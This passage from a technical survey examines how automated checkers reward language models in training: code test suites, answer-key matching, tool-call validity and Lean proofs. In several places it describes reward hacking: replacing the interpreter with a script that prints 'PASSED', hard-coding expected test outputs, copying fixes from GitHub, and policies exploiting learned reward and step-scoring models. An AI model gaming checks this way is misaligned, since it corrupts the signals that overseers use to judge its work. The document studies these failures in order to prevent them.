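Running a program is a similar computation, so the value of a test run should also depend on what the model can already predict. A run adds little once the model can foresee the result, as it can with rule 15. With rule 30, each run supplies something new, but seeing many results doesn't help the model predict the next one. Training seems most promising in cases like rule 54, where the model gradually learns from the results. These are inferences from the experiment, which did not involve test suites or rewards.

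The designer can account for the model's own ability by recording its guess about each program before the run. The designer then treats the guess as another signal and calculates what the suite adds to the label and the guess together. That amount will shrink as the model gets better at reading code, so a figure from the start of training becomes outdated. The designer has to measure the amount on real verdicts, because the simple chain rule does not always hold for time-bounded entropy.

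This view also weakens the claim that a larger model or more computing power cannot overcome the limits of human labels. When the task determines the correct answer, a stronger model may work out what the labelers missed. For the same reason, a model's judgment can add information to human labels even if it draws on no outside facts. Rodriguez Dominguez, by contrast, holds that model-generated signals bring no fundamentally new information.

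Retrieval can supply facts that reasoning cannot, such as when a particular library closes on Fridays, if neither the question nor the model's training data contains the answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats an answer as depending on the input, missing facts that the system could obtain, and missing facts that it could not. Added context raises the maximum reliability only if it carries information about the answer beyond what the input provides, so context that is a deterministic function of the input does not raise it. Even a long series of searches cannot exceed the limit set by the facts the system cannot obtain.

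By this criterion, running a self-contained program on a given input contributes no new facts, while a relevant document can. Real checkers often combine computation with new information. A program that reads a live database brings in outside facts. A test can also settle something the task left open, such as whether a list of names should ignore capitalization, and so provide information about the intended standard that no reader could have deduced. The distinction matters when a designer considers doing without the checker, because more thinking time might eventually replace running a self-contained program but won't replace a missing document.

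### Knowing where the labels are unreliable

A checker that only indicates which labels to distrust can also be useful. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) studies how many labels this knowledge saves. In the model, a learner meets contexts at random, and a fraction α of them are hard. People compare two actions in each context. On easy contexts they choose at random, and on hard ones they lean one way by a fixed amount ε, so ε = 0.1 means a split of 60 to 40. The learner must decide between two possible worlds whose rewards differ only on the hard contexts. Choosing the wrong world reduces value by γ.

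After n contexts, the expected loss of any learner is at least

(γ/4) exp(−n α κ), where κ = 4ε atanh(2ε),

and κ is about 8ε² when ε is small. Gaikwad then adds a calibration oracle, a perfect flag for hard contexts. A learner with this flag can ask for labels only on the flagged contexts and follow the majority. To bring the expected loss down to η, it needs to go through at most

(1 / (2αε²)) ln(γ/η)

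contexts on average.

Suppose that 5% of contexts are hard, people split 60 to 40 on them, and the goal is to reduce the loss to 1% of γ. The learner needs about 230 labels on hard contexts and must go through about 4,600 contexts to find them. Without the flag, someone would have to label all 4,600 to get the same 230 useful labels. The flag therefore reduces the number of labels by a factor of 1/α, which is 20 here and would be 1,000 if only one context in a thousand were hard.

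The paper's summary goes much further, claiming that a learner without the oracle needs exponentially many samples, but Gaikwad's theorems do not support this. The exponential in the lower bound describes how fast the loss may shrink as samples accumulate. Solving that bound for n in the example gives a minimum of about 790 contexts, fewer than the 4,600 in the oracle's guarantee. Both numbers grow in proportion to 1/(αε²), so the theorems establish no exponential gap between learners with and without the flag.

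The description of the labels also conflicts with the proof. According to the text, people on hard contexts favor the truly better action with probability 60% in one world and 40% in the other. But the better action is A in one world and B in the other, so people choose A 60% of the time in both. No number of labels could separate the two worlds, with or without the flag. The proof works only if people favor A in one world and B in the other. The labels on hard contexts are then informative once the learner knows which way they lean. Where people are usually wrong and nobody knows in which direction, flagged contexts need an expert or another source of evidence.

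Gaikwad also assumes that contexts arrive independently and that the set of hard contexts and the size of the bias stay fixed. A policy in training can violate the second assumption if it learns to produce more outputs of the kind that mislead people. Real flags are also imperfect. If a flag catches only half of the hard contexts, the learner must go through twice as many contexts, and every false alarm uses up a label.

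The paper proposes disagreement between two models as one kind of flag. The designer can also flag programs on which the label and the test suite disagree. In the table of 2,000 programs, they disagree on 560, including 470 of the 500 that the labelers misjudged. An expert who reviewed 560 programs at random would find about 140 of the 500. On the other 30 misjudged programs, the labeler and the suite made the same mistake, and 25 of these are wrong programs that both accepted. If the suite accepts only wrong programs that the labelers also accept, as in the leap-year example, 100 wrong programs get past both and disagreement flags none of them.

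## Check by running programs and tool calls

In the running example, the test suite rejects 2% of correct programs and accepts 10% of wrong ones. These rates depend on the tests and on the software that runs them. For example, a correct program can fail because the software crashes, and a wrong program can pass because the software left old files in place.

### How to build the check

Many coding tasks for language models come from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. The model has to fix a reported problem, or issue, in an existing project, and the tests usually come from the fix that the project's own programmers made. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe how they rebuilt the check for a benchmark of 731 such tasks. Training environments for coding models use the same format. The procedure is roughly as follows:

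1. Start a container, which is an isolated environment with its own files and software, holding the project as it was before the fix. Delete the later history of the project, which contains the answer, and block the network.
2. Let the model edit the code and run any tests it can see. Save its edits as a patch, a file that lists the changed lines.
3. Apply the patch in a fresh container, restore the original test files and add the hidden tests.
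4. Run the tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that already passed and should still pass.
5. Read the results and give a reward of 1 if all of these tests passed, and 0 otherwise.

Dan and colleagues blocked the network after a frontier model copied fixes from GitHub word for word on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. They added the fresh container because the original check ran in the environment the model had just used. A model could replace the Python interpreter there with a script that prints "PASSED" and get full marks without changing the code.

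Visible tests help the model debug its program. If they also determine the reward, the model can get the reward by hard-coding the expected outputs, so the reward should depend on tests the model can't see.

A program that never stops would hold up training, so the check needs a time limit. But a limit also fails correct programs when the check itself is slow. For Go projects, the original check ran the whole project's tests. Dan and colleagues restricted it to the relevant parts on 253 tasks, which removed timeouts and memory failures. On other tasks, the test software started up to 128 parallel processes and crashed with the message "no tests ran". Such a crash doesn't show whether the program is correct, so the designer should repair the check and rerun it instead of giving a reward of zero.

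Flaky tests sometimes fail on a correct program, for example because two processes finish in an unusual order. If a correct program has to pass 200 tests and each fails by accident once in 1,000 runs, the program fails at least one of them 18% of the time. Running the known fix 20 times before training has an 88% chance of exposing a test that fails once in ten runs, but only a 2% chance for one that fails once in 1,000. Because such rare failures are hard to find this way, it helps to require only tests that concern the task. Rerunning a failed test until it passes is risky, because a program with an intermittent bug would eventually pass too.

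Before releasing the benchmark, Dan and colleagues confirmed that, for every task, the known fix passed and an empty patch failed. This catches many faults in the setup, but the script that applies the model's patch needs its own check. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that one of the study's own scripts applied only the parts of a patch that fit and then ran the tests, so the test results were for a program the model hadn't written.

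### From test results to a reward

Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that century years count only if they are divisible by 400. The suite has three tests: 2023 (no), 2024 (yes) and 2025 (no). The model writes four programs, and GRPO compares them as one group. The table shows each program's advantage with these three tests and after the designer adds 1900 (no) and 2000 (yes).

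| Rule in the program | Passed, of 3 tests | Advantage, pass/fail | Passed, of 5 tests | Advantage, pass/fail | Advantage, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 3 | +0.58 | 5 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Every fourth year | 3 | +0.58 | 4 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Every fourth year except all century years | 3 | +0.58 | 4 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Always "no" | 2 | −1.73 | 3 | −0.58 | −1.41 |

With three tests, training raises the probability of two wrong programs as much as that of the correct one. The two added tests prevent this because they cover the exceptions to the rule.

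With partial credit, the reward is the fraction of tests passed. This is most useful when no program in the group is correct. If the group contained only the three wrong programs, a pass/fail reward would teach the model nothing, whereas partial credit would give +0.71 to the two nearly correct programs and −1.41 to the third. But training then pushes the model towards programs that are still wrong. The fraction also depends heavily on the mix of tests. A program that always answers "no" would pass about 76% of tests on randomly chosen years. One compromise is to give partial credit only in groups where no program passes every test.

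An error message can give the model more information than a pass/fail reward. In a leap-year program, for example, "1900: expected no, got yes" identifies the input that failed, so the model can correct the program before the check computes a reward. The designer can combine the two by returning messages between attempts and rewarding the final program. The messages should come from the visible tests, because a model that sees messages from the hidden ones can add a special case for 1900 and still get 2100 wrong. Rewarding only the final program does little to train the model to get the first attempt right, so a designer who needs good first attempts has to score those separately.

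### Tests that accept wrong programs

HumanEval is an older benchmark of short Python tasks. One measure of performance on it is pass@k, which is how often at least one of k programs passes the tests. Gupta and Joshi report that pass@k fell by up to 19.3–28.9% when researchers expanded the tests 80-fold, so models had been getting credit for programs that failed on less obvious inputs.

A larger test suite can still miss rare cases. The "every fourth year" program is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so a test of 100 randomly chosen years would miss the mistake 47% of the time. The third program is wrong for 1 year in 400, and the same test would miss its mistake 78% of the time. The tests for 1900 and 2000 catch both mistakes.

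MBPP, another collection of short Python tasks, has an average of 3.1 tests per task. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, drew 16 programs per task from a small coding model and ran both sets of tests on them. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. In the running example, the share is 9.3%. However, some programs fail the extra tests because those tests contain mistakes.

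### What leaky tests did to training

Zhang then trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 MBPP tasks. Zhang rewarded one copy for passing the original, leaky tests and the other only for passing the extra tests. All other settings were identical. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 training steps, with a different random seed each time. The main analyses were fixed before the data was collected. To compare the copies, Zhang used the extra tests to score their programs for 292 tasks that neither had trained on.

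During training, the copy with leaky tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward than the other copy. False positives made up 8.8% of the programs it wrote, enough to explain the difference. On the new tasks, however, it trailed the other copy by only 0.20 points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74), below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance. Both copies improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks, so the gap isn't small simply because neither learned anything.

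Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the leaky tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.6% were really wrong. Most of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty: they rejected correct code, used inputs that the task didn't allow or required a different convention. Some programs had only exceeded a time or memory limit. One person judged the programs using written rules, and the share judged wrong fell from 69% to 48% as the rules were expanded to cover more faults in the tests. Multiplying the 47.6% by the 15.3% would be a mistake, because the 15.3% was measured on programs from the model before training and the 47.6% on programs from training. During training, about 15% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, so roughly 7% of rewarded programs were really wrong.

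The test of 16 programs per task that Zhang ran before training also predicted where the false positives would occur. The table shows the results for all three models in the study. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the test put the tasks in exactly the right order.

| Model | Rank correlation with the test before training | False positives among rewarded programs, leaky tasks minus clean tasks | Share of false positives that were really wrong |
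|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.80 | 43.8 points | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 0.81 | 45.6 points | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.70 | 34.4 points | 62.8% |

The wrong rewards did little damage because most groups that contained a false positive on a mildly leaky task also contained correct programs, which earned the same reward, while programs that failed the tests still earned less. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one success, every success was a false positive, so training reinforced only wrong programs. Yet the share of false positives rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The models had already produced the same kinds of wrong output before training. Zhang concludes that the leaky tests selected existing mistakes and that the model didn't learn to exploit the tests.

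This result covers small models and short functions. Runs of 800 steps with the other two models showed no growth in false positives either, but the Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points. The average can also hide worse results on some tasks. On the 47 new MBPP tasks with leaky tests, the Qwen copy trained on leaky tests did 1.6 points worse than the other Qwen copy, although DeepSeek-Coder showed the opposite pattern. Zhang ran this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

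The training reward in such an experiment is a poor measure of ability, so the designer should score the model on new tasks with stricter tests. The designer can repair the worst test suites first, since 18 of the 250 accounted for about half of the false positives.

Larger projects have the same problem. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, solves 40.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of GitHub issues. Its developers fine-tuned it on 5,016 recorded attempts at fixing software, using only attempts whose patches passed the tests. The tests therefore determined what the model learned, as they would in reinforcement learning.

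Rajan ran 873 of these patches that were not identical to the known fix. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from that fix on an input described in the issue. A language model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches wrong. This estimate ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on how the verdicts of two model reviewers are combined. No person checked the verdicts, and the 12 projects weren't a random sample.

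Zhang's experiment and Rajan's audit show how errors in tests enter training. Neither included a model trained on human preferences for the same tasks, so they don't show how much better test rewards are than rewards based on human labels.

### Tests that reject right programs

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

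In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A correct solution with a different function name failed before any test ran. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the description left out. One description reported a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a fix for three bugs.

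The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that o3 often failed. The faulty tasks it found make up about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, and the unaudited tasks may have more. Auditing tasks that o3 often failed is also more likely to find tests that reject correct programs than tests that accept wrong ones.

Strict tests can reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible to solve from the description. On one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Training on such tests would reward a policy for recalling the original fix and give no reward for equally good solutions.

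OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, the predecessor of the benchmark that Dan and colleagues released, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers working in parallel classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The engineers found that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, compared with 4.1% in the agent investigations.

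Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the same 731 tasks, with 23 engineers spending 404 hours on the review.

| Fault | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require something that the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 | Right solutions fail |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Right solutions fail |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | Incomplete solutions pass |
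| The instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 | The task is too easy |
| The grading software or container is faulty | 228 | 19 | Right solutions fail |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The total is 66% of the benchmark, but it includes every task whose own files were changed, even if the change only limited which tests ran. The first four rows add up to 212 tasks, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

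A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the known fix, checked each repaired instruction by writing a solution from the new text alone. Dan and colleagues kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests. Designers of training tasks can use the same method to find requirements that exist only in the tests.

The method is less useful for finding wrong programs that pass the tests, and the engineers chose not to write new ones. After the repairs, Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to write wrong patches that would pass, and it succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. This experiment didn't measure whether a policy would learn to exploit the tests this way during training.

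### Tests written by language models

Writing tests by hand takes a lot of work, so designers increasingly ask language models to do it. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for tests that would reject known wrong patches, then ran 111 of them on the known fix. Six crashed or didn't run. Of the other 105, 65 (61.9%) failed, meaning they would have rejected a correct solution. Some imported code from the wrong place or repeated an argument, and one required the opposite of the documented behavior.

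A useful new test has to pass on the known fix and fail on the wrong patch. Rajan first had a language model read the tests and judge whether they met this standard. In 61 of the cases where the model approved a test, running the test gave a conclusive result. The test met the standard in 31 of these cases, failed on the known fix in 14, and passed on both the fix and the wrong patch in 16. In the clearest comparison, new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks according to the model, but running the tests confirmed only one. An earlier version of the paper reported 9 of 11 tasks as repaired because it relied on the model's judgments.

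Model-written tests work much better when the designer runs each one on both the wrong patch and the known fix, and keeps only those that fail on the patch and pass on the fix. With this filter, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B. Because the filter uses only two programs, a test that passes it can still reject another correct solution that uses different names or returns results in a different order. It is therefore worth trying each new test on several correct solutions by different people or models.

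### Tool calls that run but have no basis

A model that uses tools sends requests to other software, for example to look up an order or exchange an item. Running a request shows whether the tool accepts it, but a request can succeed even if the model had no basis for making it.

*Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in recorded conversations used as training examples. Suppose a customer gives a name but no order number. The system that produces the training example has access to the whole database, so it calls the cancellation tool with the right order number, and the tool accepts the call. A model trained to imitate this would learn to supply an order number it had no way of knowing instead of looking up the order first.

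For each call, Hu and colleagues therefore record two values. The first, e, is 1 if the call runs without error. The second, v, is 1 if the tool was available and identifiers such as order numbers had already appeared in something the model could see. A call is suitable for training only if

g = e × v = 1.

In the example, e is 1 but v is 0, so the call is excluded. If the model had looked up the order before cancelling it, both values would be 1.

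A call can pass both checks and still be wrong. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a customer asks to exchange a bottle and a lamp but then confirms only the lamp. A call to exchange both would run, and its item numbers could all come from the visible catalog. To catch such errors, Hu and colleagues also require the whole task to succeed and its necessary steps to occur in the right order. This works only if the task's success criteria reflect what the customer finally asked for.

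Failed calls stay in the conversation with their error messages, but the model isn't trained to imitate them. It learns from the justified call that follows, such as asking for a postcode after an email address fails to match. Only 10.0% of 34,772 candidate conversations contained a suitable decision after a real error, so Hu and colleagues built additional tasks that produce errors.

They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, on 11,600 to 19,900 conversations each. The average score on three tool-use benchmarks rose by 16.9 to 29.8 points. On Tau2, which simulates customer service, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 25.0% to 74.2%. These comparisons with the original models measure the effect of the whole method, including the choice of tasks and the extra training data, so they don't show how much the check on visible information contributed. One part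 of the Tau1 benchmark also contained tasks the models had seen in training.

### Choosing the tests

Hidden tests make it harder for a model to copy expected outputs, but they protect less over a long training run. A model that attempts the same task many times gradually learns from the rewards which programs pass, so the designer should keep some tests out of the reward and use them only for measurement. Hidden tests must also check only behavior that the task states, or they will reject correct programs, as the SWE-bench tests did.

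Generated tests take little effort to produce and can cover many more inputs than a person would write. Each test needs a correct expected output, which usually comes from running a reference solution. That solution can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions. A mistake in a reference solution can make many tests wrong. Generated inputs must also be valid for the task.

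In property-based testing, the designer states a rule that every correct program must satisfy, and software checks it on many inputs, so the designer doesn't have to supply the expected output for each one. For a sorting function, the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. For the leap-year function, any 400 consecutive years must include exactly 97 leap years. The "every fourth year" program gives 100, the program that excludes all century years gives 96, and the one that always answers "no" gives 0, so this property rejects all three. A property can be too weak to catch some errors. A program that applies the correct leap-year rule one year too early still gives 97, but it fails the ordinary tests for 2023 and 2024.

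## Check against answer keys and formal proofs

When a question has only one right answer, such as "What is the probability of rolling two sixes?", a checker compares the model's final answer with a stored answer key. A proof has no final answer to compare, but a proof assistant can check the argument itself once someone has translated the problem into a formal language.

### How answer matching works

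A typical checker works as follows:

1. Extract the final answer. The prompt tells the model to put its answer in a fixed place, usually a box, and a script copies the contents.
2. Normalise the answer. The script removes differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces or a period at the end.
3. Compare the answer with the key as text, and accept it if the two are identical.
4. Otherwise, convert both to numbers and accept the answer if they differ by less than a set tolerance.
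5. If they contain variables, let algebra software subtract one from the other and accept the answer if the difference simplifies to zero.

Suppose the key is "1/2" and the model answers "0.5". The text comparison fails, but the fourth step converts both to 0.5 and accepts the answer. The fifth step also matches x(x + 1) with x² + x.

Leaving out the later steps can penalize correct answers during training. Suppose four of eight answers to this problem are right, two written as "1/2" and two as "0.5". A checker that compares only text accepts just the "1/2" answers. GRPO then gives those two an advantage of +1.73 and gives the "0.5" answers −0.58, the same as the wrong ones. With the numerical comparison, all four right answers get +1 and the four wrong ones get −1.

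The tolerance can cause errors of its own. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a checker that compared text, numbers and algebra in that order, with a relative tolerance of 0.01%. It rejected all answers that were off by one when the key was below 10,000 but accepted them all when the key was 10,000 or more, because 10,001 differs from 10,000 by 0.01%. To prevent this, the designer can require exact equality whenever the key is a whole number.

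Some answers are equivalent only in the context of the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the problem asked for an angle and a rule-based checker rejected the model's answer of 45° when the key was π/4. Writing a rule for every such case takes a lot of work, and a rule that suits one question can be wrong for another.

### How often answer checkers err

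Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the checker accepts. Huang and colleagues measured both for three widely used rule-based checkers. They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model answer questions from four mathematics datasets and one dataset covering other subjects, such as physics and finance. GPT-4o labeled whether each answer matched the key, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers.

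| Checker | Precision, mathematics | Recall, mathematics (average) | Recall, hardest mathematics dataset | Precision, general science | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face (Math-Verify) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

These checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many answers that are equivalent to the key. If half of a model's answers are right, a checker with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.86 rejects 14% of the right answers and accepts about 1% of the wrong ones. Its Youden index is 0.85, close to the 0.88 of the test suite in the running example, which has the opposite weakness of accepting wrong answers.

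Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that these models solve harder problems, whose answers take forms the rules don't cover. A checker that worked well for one model may therefore need retesting on a stronger one.

Published error rates can have different denominators. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 of 500 answers, or 10.4%, and wrongly accepted none. One rejected answer was 0.028672, which equals the key, 448/15625. The 500 include the model's wrong answers, so the checker rejected more than 10.4% of the right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit from *TinyV* (2025) in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. That share of rejections depends on how often the model was right as well as on the checker. *TinyV* lists differences in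 language, formatting and notation as the most common causes of wrong rejections.

Xin measured false negatives without needing anyone to judge the answers. The method rewrites a correct answer in a way that can't change its meaning, such as adding a period, so any rejection must be a mistake. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting, including some that deliberately changed the meaning, to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations.

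| Configuration | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normalisation only | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Fractions not in lowest terms (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, reading mathematical notation | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

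The last two rows show two configurations of the same library, which gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the answers. The second configuration's failures were all crashes, and it never rejected an equivalent answer that it could read.

The percentages don't rank the checkers reliably. Xin scored each configuration only on the formats it is supposed to handle, so the test answers differed between configurations. About 2,000 of the reference answers were also synthetic. Without them, the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%, and the top two configurations swap places. Real models also produce some kinds of rewriting more often than others, which may be why Math-Verify did much better on the real answers that Huang and colleagues collected.

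A designer can still use Xin's method before training. They can feed every key to the checker as if it were an answer, then repeat the test with a period or line break added, and with the key rewritten as an equivalent fraction or decimal. These tests take very little work and would have revealed most of the failures in the table. Counting crashes separately from rejections also helps.

Even a checker with many false negatives can provide a useful reward. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the general-science questions with the rule-based Hugging Face checker, which accepted only 47% of right answers. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 36.4% to 41.4%. It reached 45.0% when a small language model reviewed the answers the checker had rejected. Other methods keep the rule-based checker and correct the training update for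 its estimated rate of false negatives.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known model trained on answer keys. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a first version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They started from a pre-trained model and did not fine-tune it on example answers first, because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

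At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO compared the answers to each question with one another. The reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The accuracy reward depended on whether the boxed answer matched the key or, for programming problems, whether the program passed its tests. The format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between prescribed tags, but neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. Over 10,400 steps, the checkers graded about 5.3 million answers.

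The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Choosing the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew longer, and it checked and revised its own steps more often.

Guo and colleagues say they didn't use learned reward models on reasoning tasks because the policy had learned to exploit such models during large-scale training. They add that retraining the reward models would have required a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

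DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To produce DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added fine-tuning on example answers and further reinforcement learning that included rewards from learned models for helpfulness and safety. They used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

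| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The additional stages barely changed the mathematics score but greatly improved instruction-following and the score for preferred answers. Through training against answer keys, the model had learned to solve competition problems but had not become a good assistant.

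The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is relative to the same model before training. Guo and colleagues did not train another copy on human labels for the same problems, so the rise doesn't show how much better answer keys are than human labels. They attribute part of the success to abilities the model already had. Its pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say they did not include those pages on purpose.

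A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called DeepSeek-R1 "quite influential", and Gupta and Joshi write that most open reasoning models now rely on checker-based rewards with GRPO. Research on how checker errors affect training covers a much narrower range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Developers have since extended the method to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where answers seldom have one fixed form and a language model often has to judge them.

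### Wrong keys

Huang and colleagues' precision of 0.99 means that accepted answers almost always match the key, not that the key is right. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as deliberately bad keys. But 16.4% of these answers were correct and had been marked wrong because the original key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form. The same study found errors in 62% of a sample of tasks that involve turning questions into database queries.

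If no answer matches a wrong key, the model learns nothing from that problem. The harm is greater when the key contains a mistake that the model also tends to make. If one of eight answers repeats the mistake, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, while every right answer gets −0.38. The deliberately bad keys contained such mistakes because they came from the model's own errors. They lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were bad and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

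Rechecking every key by hand takes a lot of work, so the designer can first have several strong models solve each problem. A person then reviews the problems where the models agree with one another but not with the key. This won't find a wrong key if the models reach the same wrong answer as the key.

Sometimes the problem itself is wrong. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found a problem about whole numbers x and y with x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It states that, with u = y − 2x, the solutions are given by

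x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ.

For n = 1 this gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5. But then the left side of the original equation is 28 and the right side is 40. The problem's source had swapped x and u. With u + x√3 on the left, n = 1 gives x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides equal 16.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. An answer checker would give this solution full reward, and training would make the faulty method more likely. That matters even to users who only need the number, because the method fails on most other fractions.

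Checking each step would catch the mistake, but it requires many more judgments. Suppose each of the 5.3 million answers in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run had 20 steps. At one minute per step, people would need about 1.8 million hours to check them all. Requiring every step to be right is also a stricter standard. Emadi (2026) points out in *The Critical Horizon* that if each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A reward that adds up the correct steps would still give such chains an average of 99 points out of 100.

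Emadi also asks when final answers alone stop being enough. In the paper's model, each later step blurs the connection between an early step and the outcome, so that only a fraction η of the signal remains. If n is the number of solutions observed and Δ² the initial strength of the signal, the earliest step that can be judged from outcomes lies roughly

ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps before the end. With 10,000 solutions, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, this distance is about 47 steps. Ten times as many solutions would add only about 14 more. For longer chains, Emadi recommends checks at intermediate points, spaced evenly if every step loses the same share of the signal.

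This limit applies to judging a particular early step. Models can still learn long solutions from final answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, learned to write reasoning thousands of tokens long without any step labels. A designer would have to estimate η, because the figures above come from an example about manufacturing computer chips.

A language model can score the steps at a much lower cost than people, but the policy may learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi report that in one experiment, 43% of the reward gained from a step-scoring model disappeared when researchers rephrased the solutions. The policy had partly learned a writing style that the model scored highly. In another experiment, a policy trained on step scores fell from 71% to 31% on GSM8K. One safer arrangement uses the step scores only when every final answer in the group is wrong, so they can't override the answer key.

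### What a proof assistant guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. In training, the model receives a formal statement, writes a proof and gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it. This saves people the long work of checking each step, and nobody has to write an answer key.

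The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement expresses the intended problem. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. Conversely, (n − 1) + 1 = n is always true in ordinary arithmetic but fails in Lean when n = 0, so no model could prove it for all n.

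Ammanamanchi and colleagues found several other kinds of mistranslation. One formal statement included an inequality but left out the instruction to determine when the two sides are equal, which made the problem easier. Another contained contradictory conditions. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so a model could "solve" the problem without doing the intended mathematics.

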